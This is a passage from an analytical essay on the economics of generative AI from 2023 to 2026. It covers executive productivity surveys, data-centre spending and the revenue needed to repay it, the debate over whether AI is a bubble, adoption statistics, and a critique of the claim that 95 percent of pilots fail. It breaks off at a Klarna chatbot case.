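If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 1 percent and cut jobs by 0.3 percent, the implied gain in output per worker is about 1.3 percent. For 2025 the average implied gain was 0.6 percent, but executives who estimated the gain directly put it at around 2 percent. The smaller figure still depends on executives' opinions about how much of their revenue came from AI, so "implied" describes it better than "measured", the word used in the abstract of an earlier version from March 2026.

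PwC, a consulting and accounting firm, surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. Only 12 percent said that AI had both raised revenue and lowered costs, while 56 percent had seen neither. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* describes that majority as getting "nothing out of it", which slightly overstates the result, because AI could have improved a product or saved staff time without yet changing revenue or costs.

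Section, a company that sells AI training, surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers. Two-thirds of non-managers said AI saved them between zero and two hours a week, while more than 40 percent of executives said it saved them more than eight. Section has a reason to publicise this gap, since training might fix it.

The executives' figure looks high compared with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and only 7 percent used it for more than five. Someone who saved eight hours a week in 1.5 hours of use would be doing 9.5 hours of work in that time, more than six times as fast as before. Section may have reached more enthusiastic users, but it is unlikely that so many of them worked that fast.

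### Testing the explanations for the gap

AI may suit executives' work better than other employees' work. Executives read and write a lot of messages, and in the public sector survey the most common use of generative AI was writing emails. Among supervisors there, 77 percent used it, compared with 62 percent of other staff. But in a study of 5,172 customer support agents, which Lobentanzer summarises, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, with the least experienced agents gaining the most. The best agents saw smaller gains and occasional losses of quality. If that pattern held in offices generally, junior staff would gain more than executives, but nobody has run a trial on executives.

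Better tools could explain some of the difference. Platformer suggests that people who use AI daily are more likely to pay for the best models, while others use whatever comes with their email account. Consistent with this, people in METR's survey who used coding agents such as Claude Code reported larger gains. But enthusiasts are also more likely to seek out those tools, so a survey cannot separate the effect of the tools on the estimates from that of enthusiasm. Using more tools does not always help. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers, who reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more.

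Executives are also further from the errors. A manager who drafts a plan with AI in ten minutes instead of an hour saves 50 minutes. If six subordinates each spend ten minutes working out which parts are wrong, the company loses ten minutes overall, but the manager sees only the saving. Platformer cites a Workday study in which reviewing AI-generated material took up much of the time employees said they had saved. It also cites a survey on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but is not useful. In that survey, about 40 percent of workslop came from colleagues at the same level and at least 16 percent came from above, so distance from errors cannot be only a problem of rank. The explanation is plausible and easy to test, because a company could record the time recipients spend on AI-drafted documents as well as the time saved in drafting them.

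Incentives matter too, and they seem to affect public statements most. Rogelberg reports that the *Financial Times* counted 374 S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI in calls with investors between September 2024 and 2025, and most of them described its effects as entirely positive. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which central banks helped to run, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that executives are more sober in a confidential questionnaire than in front of shareholders.

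Staff may have the opposite incentive. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution told Platformer that workers who fear for their jobs are less enthusiastic about AI, and that productivity gains might follow from enthusiasm. The average American employee in the same project by Yotzov and colleagues does not fit this account, though it may be true in some offices. In December 2025, about 3,000 employees answered the same questions as the executives. They expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, whereas American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2 percent. The employees were also more positive than the executives about what AI had already done for productivity, the reverse of Section's result. Executives are therefore not simply more optimistic than their staff, since they gave high estimates when Section asked about their own hours but low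 ones when the economists asked about their companies' sales.

Baslandze and colleagues prefer delayed revenue as the explanation for the gap in their survey. A company may finish reports faster this year but win more customers only next year, once it has learned how to use the time it saves. They note that in all four groups of industries, the gains in output per worker that executives reported for 2025 were close to the implied gains they expected for 2026. This pattern is consistent with revenue arriving a year late, but the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so it could also reflect their assumption that revenue would be delayed.

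By the end of 2026, the executives will have a year of sales to compare with their forecasts. If AI's effect on revenue was only delayed, the average implied gain for 2026 should be near the 1.8 percent they expected. If it is still about 0.6 percent while executives keep reporting much larger gains in output per worker, delay will be a less likely explanation, and low-value work or forgotten time spent checking AI's output will be more likely.

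## Investment in generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Companies committed most of the money in the AI boom before anyone could measure how the technology affected their customers' sales. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which own a large share of the world's data centres, together spent roughly $150 billion on capital investment in 2023 and about $410 billion in 2025. They plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

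### The first money and the first doubts

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI that press reports put at $10 billion. That May, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, forecast sales of $11 billion for the coming quarter. Analysts had expected about $7 billion, and Nvidia's shares rose 24 percent the next day. Investors also backed companies that had nothing to sell yet, such as the French start-up Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023, four weeks after its founding.

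Nvidia's sales showed that companies were buying chips, but not that the buyers would earn their money back. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that this would take $600 billion a year in revenue. He expected Nvidia to be selling data-centre chips at a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled that because chips are only about half the cost of owning and running a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could keep half their revenue as gross margin. Even with generous guesses about what the large technology companies would earn from AI, he thought about $500 billion of the $600 billion was missing. OpenAI's revenue was then about $3.4 billion a year.

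Cahn's calculation gives the revenue that a year's purchase of chips must earn over its working life, as he explained in an earlier version. Many readers compared the $600 billion with a single year's AI revenue, which exaggerates the gap. Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year, still far more than anyone was earning from AI in 2024.

The same month, Goldman Sachs published interviews and forecasts on whether companies were spending too much on AI for too little benefit. Its head of stock research, Jim Covello, doubted that the technology could solve problems complex enough to justify about $1 trillion of spending. The economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American productivity by only about 0.5 percent over ten years, while Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist, forecast about 9 percent.

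In early August the S&P 500 had its biggest sell-off in two years. The reporter Sharon Goldman wrote the next day of a growing sense that the generative AI bubble had begun to deflate. She pointed out that large companies could not put their AI projects into use because they worried about accuracy, liability and security.

The doubters' predictions were wrong. The four companies' spending roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew about fifteenfold, and AI models later solved research-level mathematics problems. A second scare came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had needed relatively little computing to train. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day. Its shares reached a new record within six months.

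### Why companies kept spending

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, explained the companies' reasoning in July 2024 when he told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that if Alphabet built too much, it could use the spare capacity elsewhere in its business.

Suppose a company would waste $50 billion on extra data centres if demand is weak, but would lose $200 billion of future profit if demand is strong and it hasn't built them. It should build whenever it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 20 percent. But its rivals will make the same calculation. If four companies each spend $50 billion and customers need only half of the capacity, they waste $100 billion in total, even though demand is strong. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute likewise explains the heavy spending as a race to be among the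 first companies whose AI products people adopt.

Imitation among investors can add to the spending. Suppose a start-up is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor's own research is right 60 percent of the time. If the first two investors put money in, a third whose research is discouraging should still follow them, because two favourable findings outweigh one unfavourable finding. Every later investor is in the same position, so a hundred investors may be relying on the research of two. Economists call this an informational cascade. If the start-up is bad, the first two investors will both misjudge it 16 percent of the time. Cascades are hard to prove, because investors who make the same choice may simply have the same information. One possible case is Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. It reached a valuation of $32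 billion within a year without releasing a product, so its investors had little to go on except the founders' reputations and one another's decisions.

Suppliers also finance their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, and in February 2026 it put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Makers of telephone equipment similarly lent money to their customers in the late 1990s and lost much of it when those customers failed.

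Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of sales. In effect, it has paid $3 billion for shares with a stated value of $10 billion, which may be a good bargain. But an outsider who treats those sales as evidence of demand is counting the chip maker's own money. In 2026 this kind of investment accounted for only a small part of Nvidia's sales. The $30 billion it invested in OpenAI was about a tenth of a year's revenue from its data-centre business.

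### Exaggerated claims about AI

Some companies said they used AI when they did not, or overstated what it did, a practice that American regulators call "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their data in its investment models.

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. The Federal Trade Commission also acted against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

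In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to buy things for its users. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and almost none were automated. An investor who tried the app would have seen the order go through but could not have known whether software or a person had placed it.

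These sums are tiny compared with spending on data centres, so fraud of this kind cannot explain much of the boom. Regulators can more easily prove that a company lied about a system it had already sold than show that a forecast was unreasonable, so the cases are weak evidence of how much honest exaggeration there was.

### The revenue that the spending requires

A company that borrows money for data centres has to pay it back with interest while the equipment still works. If it spends an amount C, pays a yearly return r to lenders and shareholders, and uses the equipment for L years, equal yearly payments come to

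annual cost = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L).

The companies plan to invest $740 billion in 2026. If they need a 10 percent annual return and the equipment lasts five years, the annual cost is about $195 billion. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 percent of sales, the remaining 60 percent has to cover that $195 billion, so the companies need sales of about $325 billion a year.

| Working life of the equipment | Annual cost | Annual sales needed at a 60 percent margin |
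|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $298 billion | $496 billion |
| 5 years | $195 billion | $325 billion |
| 8 years | $139 billion | $231 billion |

These figures overstate the requirement for AI because they include other spending. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all four companies run ordinary software and storage in their data centres. If a quarter of the spending were unrelated to AI, the five-year figure would fall to $244 billion. Buildings and power equipment also last much longer than chips. If half the money goes into chips that last five years and half into structures that last twenty, the companies need about $235 billion a year. Some of the return will not appear as AI sales, since Meta and Google use AI to choose which advertisements people see.

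The figures also understate the sales required because they cover only one year's spending. If the companies spent $740 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be paying for five years' purchases at once and would need about $1.6 trillion in annual sales.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) uses another version of the calculation, in which revenue must cover running costs, an equal share of the purchase price each year, and a return on the capital still tied up. With the same assumptions, the required revenue is $370 billion in the first year and falls to about $271 billion in the fifth, as the equipment loses value. The result therefore depends on how long the equipment lasts but not much on the method.

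### What the companies had earned by late 2026

Anthropic published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth, however, had slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed the high price of computing rented on short contracts, and it also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations.

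The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into Anthropic's shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company was profitable. It had generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. He wrote a few days before the third-quarter figures came out, but he was right that the net loss is a poor measure of the business.

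Anthropic's spending commitments matter more for its future. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing, and AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within twelve months. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion. If revenue grows, Anthropic will easily meet the payments, but if growth stops, it will be short of money, and the companies that built data centres for it may be too.

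In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. By December 4 Anthropic's shares were trading about 45 percent above the offer price.

OpenAI is a private company, so most of what is known about its finances comes from leaks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It told Forlini that revenue from business customers had doubled, on an annualised basis, in the third quarter.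 Annualised figures project a short period's revenue over a full year, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own.

Cloud providers had strong demand. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's grew by 48 percent (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply. But Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, partly because its search business was growing more slowly. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

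The fall spread a week later. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent, which left it nearly 12 percent below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia fell 9 percent and its rival AMD 17 percent. Investors feared that the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that they also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record. Reports that OpenAI's growth had slowed contributed to another fall on December 4.

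Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's reported revenue total about $118 billion a year, a little over a third of the $325 billion a year that the 2026 spending requires if the assets last five years. The total excludes revenue from AI products sold by Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies. However, AI developers pass only part of their revenue to data centre owners, and some of what they pay comes from investors rather than customers. Much of the capacity bought in 2026 will not earn revenue until 2027 or later, so the comparison shows how much revenue must grow, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

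### The effect on American output

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated how much the AI boom had enlarged the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that 75 percent of this extra spending went on imports, mainly computers, which do not count towards American output. The boom's contribution was therefore only about a third of a percent of GDP.

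Furman then put the spending into the model that Federal Reserve staff use, which allows for effects such as higher interest rates discouraging other investment. In the model, building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The total was about 0.6 percent after including the rise in AI shares, which makes households richer and leads them to spend more. If the boom ended and the share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after, which is far from a recession.

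The finance scholar Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh gave Columbia Business School a much higher estimate: "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Furman's figure is a better-supported estimate of the direct effect because he explicitly subtracts imports. But he warns in *What If?*, a collection of similar simulations, that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and handles the financial system poorly, so it could understate the damage from a crash in which lenders lost money.

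Furman left out any productivity gains, which he called "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the effect on national productivity appeared small so far, and that a recent improvement probably had causes older than generative AI.

### The case that AI is a bubble

Whether AI shares are in a bubble depends on how much the companies are likely to earn. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year, and that in five years investors will pay 25 times its yearly profit, with profit at a quarter of sales. To justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would then need sales of about $390 billion a year, nearly six times its annual rate in the third quarter. Sales would have to grow about 42 percent a year. The share price in early December would require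 sales of about $560 billion, or growth of about 52 percent a year.

Amazon took eight years to make a similar climb, from $61 billion of sales in 2012 to $386 billion in 2020. Nvidia grew much faster. It sold $61 billion in the year to January 2024 and, according to Wang and Chen, $82 billion in a single quarter by early 2026. Growth like this is possible, but an investor who pays for it in advance will lose money if the company grows well but more slowly than that.

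The case for a bubble includes three concerns besides high valuations. First, competition may pass the benefits of AI to customers. Anthropic's filing showed that lower prices and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million in one quarter, and OpenAI's growth reportedly stalled while several rivals released well-received models. Second, investors' money pays for some of the demand. Third, most executives in the survey by central banks and universities reported that AI had no effect on sales per employee. If they are right and no effect appears later, their companies have little reason to keep raising their AI budgets.

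The figures for late 2026 support parts of this case. OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, which is a warning, but two months is a short time, and customers may have moved to Anthropic without spending less overall. The fall in share prices is weaker evidence. The 12 percent drop is small compared with the Nasdaq's 78 percent loss after 2000, and investors sold in November partly because they feared companies would be unable to build enough.

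### The case that demand justifies the spending

Supporters of the spending can point to revenue that the dot-com companies never had. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and the companies renting out computing say they cannot meet demand. Their owners are among the most profitable companies in the world, including Microsoft, which earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, which leaves a lot of room for growth if those firms find it useful.

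Capital has also been available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as its test case, concluded in August that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. Anthropic's offering three months later fits that conclusion, but OpenAI had difficulty raising a quarter as much, so the conclusion does not apply equally to every company.

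Executives' spending shows how confident they are. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a June 2026 working paper by Wachter and Wachter, starts from the premise that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow as fast as their investment. In its model of an economy with rare productivity booms, spending on this scale is sensible if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Odlyzko inferred railway shareholders' confidence in a similar way, and those shareholders turned out to be badly wrong, so executives' confidence is not evidence that the boom will come.

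Demand has to keep growing quickly for several years to justify current spending. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by 50 percent a year from $118 billion, it would pass $325 billion in about two and a half years. But if the large companies kept spending $740 billion a year, three years of purchases would require about $975 billion in annual revenue. To reach that in three years, the two developers would have to double their revenue every year, unless other AI products brought in a large part of the money. Anthropic grew far faster than that in the past year, but OpenAI reportedly did not grow in the last two months. Current demand therefore appears strong, but it is unclear whether it will grow enough to support spending on this scale.

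### A framework for testing the bubble

Wang and Chen set out to combine the methods that economists use to detect bubbles. They propose five steps. A researcher would first measure how much each company's business depends on AI, because a company may only mention it in its marketing. She would then estimate what each company is worth from its future cash flows, under several scenarios, and calculate

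residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated value).

If a share costs $150 and its estimated value is $100, the result is about 0.41. A high result may mean that there is a bubble or that the estimate missed something valuable.

The third step is to test whether prices grow explosively, meaning they rise faster the higher they already are. The standard test fits an equation to see whether today's change in price depends positively on yesterday's price. But a company's profits can also grow explosively for a time, so a positive result does not prove that investors are irrational. The fourth step is to measure hype through news coverage, flows of money into funds and new share issues. The fifth is to check whether capital spending can pay for itself.

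Wang and Chen reviewed other people's evidence, without running any of these tests themselves, and concluded that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They saw the strongest support for leading chip makers, which already have large revenues and high margins. They thought bubble risk was greatest among highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, speculative data-centre projects, and assets whose value depends on distant gains in productivity.

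Their advice to judge each kind of company separately is sound, because Nvidia and a start-up without a product are too different to share one label. Their verdict is an informed judgment from May 2026, and it is loose enough to fit many outcomes. Chip makers, which they had rated as the best supported, had some of the sharpest falls in the November sell-off. One bad day cannot refute that rating, but a researcher could use their tests to find out whether chip shares had risen further ahead of earnings than they believed.

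### What a crash would leave behind

In *Boom* (2024), Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that some bubbles speed up progress. Shared and excessive optimism persuades many people to work on different parts of a problem at once, when each part would be worthless without the others. For example, a company will build a data centre only if it expects better models, while developers can train better models only if somebody builds the data centres. Hobart and Huber's examples include the Apollo programme and Moore's law. They chose cases that succeeded, so their book cannot show how often such optimism wastes money without speeding up progress.

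In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), William Janeway, an economist and former venture capitalist, gives a more useful test, which is to ask what a bubble pays for and where the speculation takes place. If investors overpay for shares in companies building something useful, they lose money and society keeps the product. If banks and other lenders financed the boom, their losses can cut off credit to everyone else. Perez likewise expects the infrastructure from a frenzy to support later growth.

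The AI boom has been getting riskier. The large technology companies first paid for it from their profits, but four of the five biggest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin published in January 2026, forecast a shift towards debt, with a fast-growing share from private lenders. It judged the risk to financial stability moderate, and noted that share prices had risen far beyond what debt pricing implied. Spending is likely to grow. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, described in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, puts the total cost of the buildout at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of American GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications took.

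Whether society would keep something useful depends largely on the chips, which, unlike railway track or fibre, lose much of their value while waiting for customers. A chip with a five-year life that sits idle for two years loses 40 percent of its working time. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic and that the companies were overstating their profits. Nvidia replied that its customers' accounting matched how long the chips lasted. On the assumptions used above, shortening the chips' life from five years to three raises the sales needed from $325 billion to $496 billion.

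The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by a chip's life. An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its power costs. Suppose one needs a kilowatt of electricity, including cooling, at 8 cents an hour. Even if its rent has fallen from $2.50 an hour to 80 cents, it is still worth running. But many data centres cannot get more power, so a new chip may have to take an old one's place. If the new chip does three times as much work per kilowatt, it can earn $2.40 an hour with the same power, or about $14,000 a year more than the old one. If the new equipment costs $40,000 per kilowatt and lasts five years, financing it costs about $10,600 a year, so replacing the old chip is profitable even though it still works.

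A shortage of power therefore shortens the useful life of chips but makes the rest of the site more valuable. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists power infrastructure, cooling and network equipment alongside chips as part of the spending in the boom. A buyer who took over a bankrupt data centre in 2031 would get a building and a grid connection with many years of use left, but would probably have to replace most of the chips installed in 2026.

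## From pilots to regular use: where value has appeared, 2023 to 2026

The data centres will pay for themselves only if customers keep using AI after the novelty wears off. Investors can revalue a company in an afternoon, but its customers may need to use a product in their own work for months or years to learn what it is worth to them.

### What happens to a pilot

Companies usually start a pilot after seeing a good demonstration. The supplier chooses the examples in the demonstration, but the pilot runs on the company's own records, with their missing fields and duplicate customers. In an October 2025 survey by Gartner (2025), 45 percent of marketing-technology leaders who were piloting or using AI agents thought that suppliers' agents fell short of the promised performance. Half of the leaders said their own organisations lacked the data and systems that agents need, so the suppliers were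 not always to blame.

Next, the cost of checking becomes visible. The value of using AI on one piece of work is roughly

net gain = s − c − e × L − f,

where s is the value of the staff time saved, c the cost of checking, e the share of cases in which a mistake gets past the check, L the cost of such a mistake, and f the supplier's fee. Suppose AI drafts replies to refund requests. Each draft saves $3 of staff time, takes $1 of time to check and costs 20 cents, and a mistake that reaches a customer costs $40 to put right. If 2 percent of replies contain such a mistake, the company gains $1 per reply. If 5 percent do, it loses 20 cents. A pilot of 50 replies may not settle which is true. At a 2 percent rate it will contain no mistakes 36 percent of the time, and even at 5 percent it will contain none 8 percent of the time. After a few thousand replies the difference is obvious.

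Some of the checking falls on people outside the pilot. CircleCI runs a service that tests and assembles new code for software teams. Its data, cited in an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, covers 28 million runs and shows that activity rose by 59 percent, while the median team's activity on the main version of its product fell by 7 percent. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team any more, but verification, review and security did.

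Companies can then take a long time to decide whether to renew the contract. McDonald's tried AI order-taking at its drive-throughs for three years before ending the effort, and the system made mistakes such as trying to add bacon to an ice cream (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Fear of rivals can delay the decision further. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, 64 percent said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

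Good uses of AI often spread without anyone in charge choosing them. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but who preferred to draft with ChatGPT, which cost about $20 a month. Judged by that purchase alone, the firm's use of AI would look disappointing, even though she had found a use for it that she kept.

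### How many organisations use AI

Estimates of adoption in 2026 range from 17 percent to nearly 90 percent because they count different things. The main American source is the Census Bureau's business survey, which goes to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the survey's results. The Bureau surveyed workers instead for *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the business survey with figures from the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. Gartner (2026) reports only on AI agents.

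| Share | Who was counted | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Organisations (Gartner, October 2026) | Has deployed AI agents |
| 25% | American businesses with employees (Kent Applied, late October 2026) | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| 55% | American workers (U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026) | Used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks |
| 56% | American businesses that use Ramp (Benaich, September 2026) | Paid for an AI product that month |
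| Nearly 90% | McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries (Benaich, May and June 2026) | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

Much of the gap comes from firm size, because a simple count of businesses gives a café with four staff the same weight as a bank. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 paper that uses Census data, 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions.

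*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Even if everyone at the adopting firms used it, 9 percent of all workers must have been using it elsewhere. Some of them were government or self-employed workers, whom the business survey leaves out, but others probably worked at firms whose managers did not know they were using it.

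Changes to the Census Bureau's survey question have made the trend in business AI use easy to misread. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of businesses said they used AI in producing goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. In October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the bureau reworded the question to ask about "SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name made little difference. The rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

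Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, returned to a September 2025 chart that had seemed to show adoption among large companies falling from about 14 percent to 12. The apparent decline was temporary. Under the broader question, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October.

The S-shaped curve from the start of this account fits the rise so far but gives little indication of where it will end. The national rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If every business will eventually use AI, a curve fitted to that rise reaches its halfway point at the end of 2028. If only half of them ever will, adoption had already reached its halfway point in October 2026. In October 2027, the two curves would be only about two percentage points apart,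 at 35 and 33 percent.

Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption a few months ahead. Around the turn of the year they expected the rate to reach 22 percent within six months, and in July it stood between 21.5 and 21.8. Gartner's forecast for agents would require adoption to more than triple, since 17 percent of organisations have deployed them and more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Gartner also expects organisations to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls.

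Both could happen. A company that starts ten projects and cancels four still has six, and a company that never cancels any is probably not checking whether they work. But the 40 percent figure is a forecast that would be hard to verify, because nobody keeps a register of companies' agent projects and a failing project can continue under a new name.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally et al.), widely quoted in August 2025, reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" on $30 billion to $40 billion of spending. The report came from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, which develops standards for AI agents. Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that about 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth and that the research rested on 150 interviews, but the report itself lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Technology shares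 fell that week, which Fortune (2025) attributed partly to the report and partly to remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The 95 percent does not describe pilots. The report gives these shares of organisations:

| Kind of AI | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

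The other 95 percent in the second row includes the 80 percent of organisations that never ran a pilot of such a tool. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. Among organisations that piloted general-purpose chatbots, four in five succeeded. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, made this correction and also pointed out that all four people behind the report worked on AI agents, the kind of product it recommends as the solution.

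The sample is also small. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three, and if the count was three, the rate in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percent. About ten of the organisations would have run pilots, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. In the main text, a tool succeeded if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it had to move beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and they measured the return six months after the pilot. A tool could count as a failure if it broke even, would pay off in its second year, or had a benefit nobody could measure. A procurement executive at a drug company asked them how he could justify a tool that made his team faster but did not directly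 raise revenue or cut costs.

Wiblin overcorrects when he says that a quarter of these custom applications "rapidly turn a profit". The report counted gains in productivity as well as profit, and it relied on interviewees' own judgments, which can be badly wrong, as METR's 2025 trial showed. Still, the figures in other surveys are closer to one in four than to one in twenty. The chief executives in IBM's survey said about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the promised return and 16 percent had spread across the whole company. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on earnings.

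The most useful part of the report may be its anecdotes about where companies saved money. Executives allotted about half of a hypothetical AI budget to sales and marketing, where results are easy to count. But some of the largest savings came from back offices, where companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by cancelling contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing.

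### Klarna's chatbot

The Swedish payments company Klarna has published more figures than most companies about replacing outsourced customer service. It introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. OpenAI reported that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and were as satisfied as with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year.

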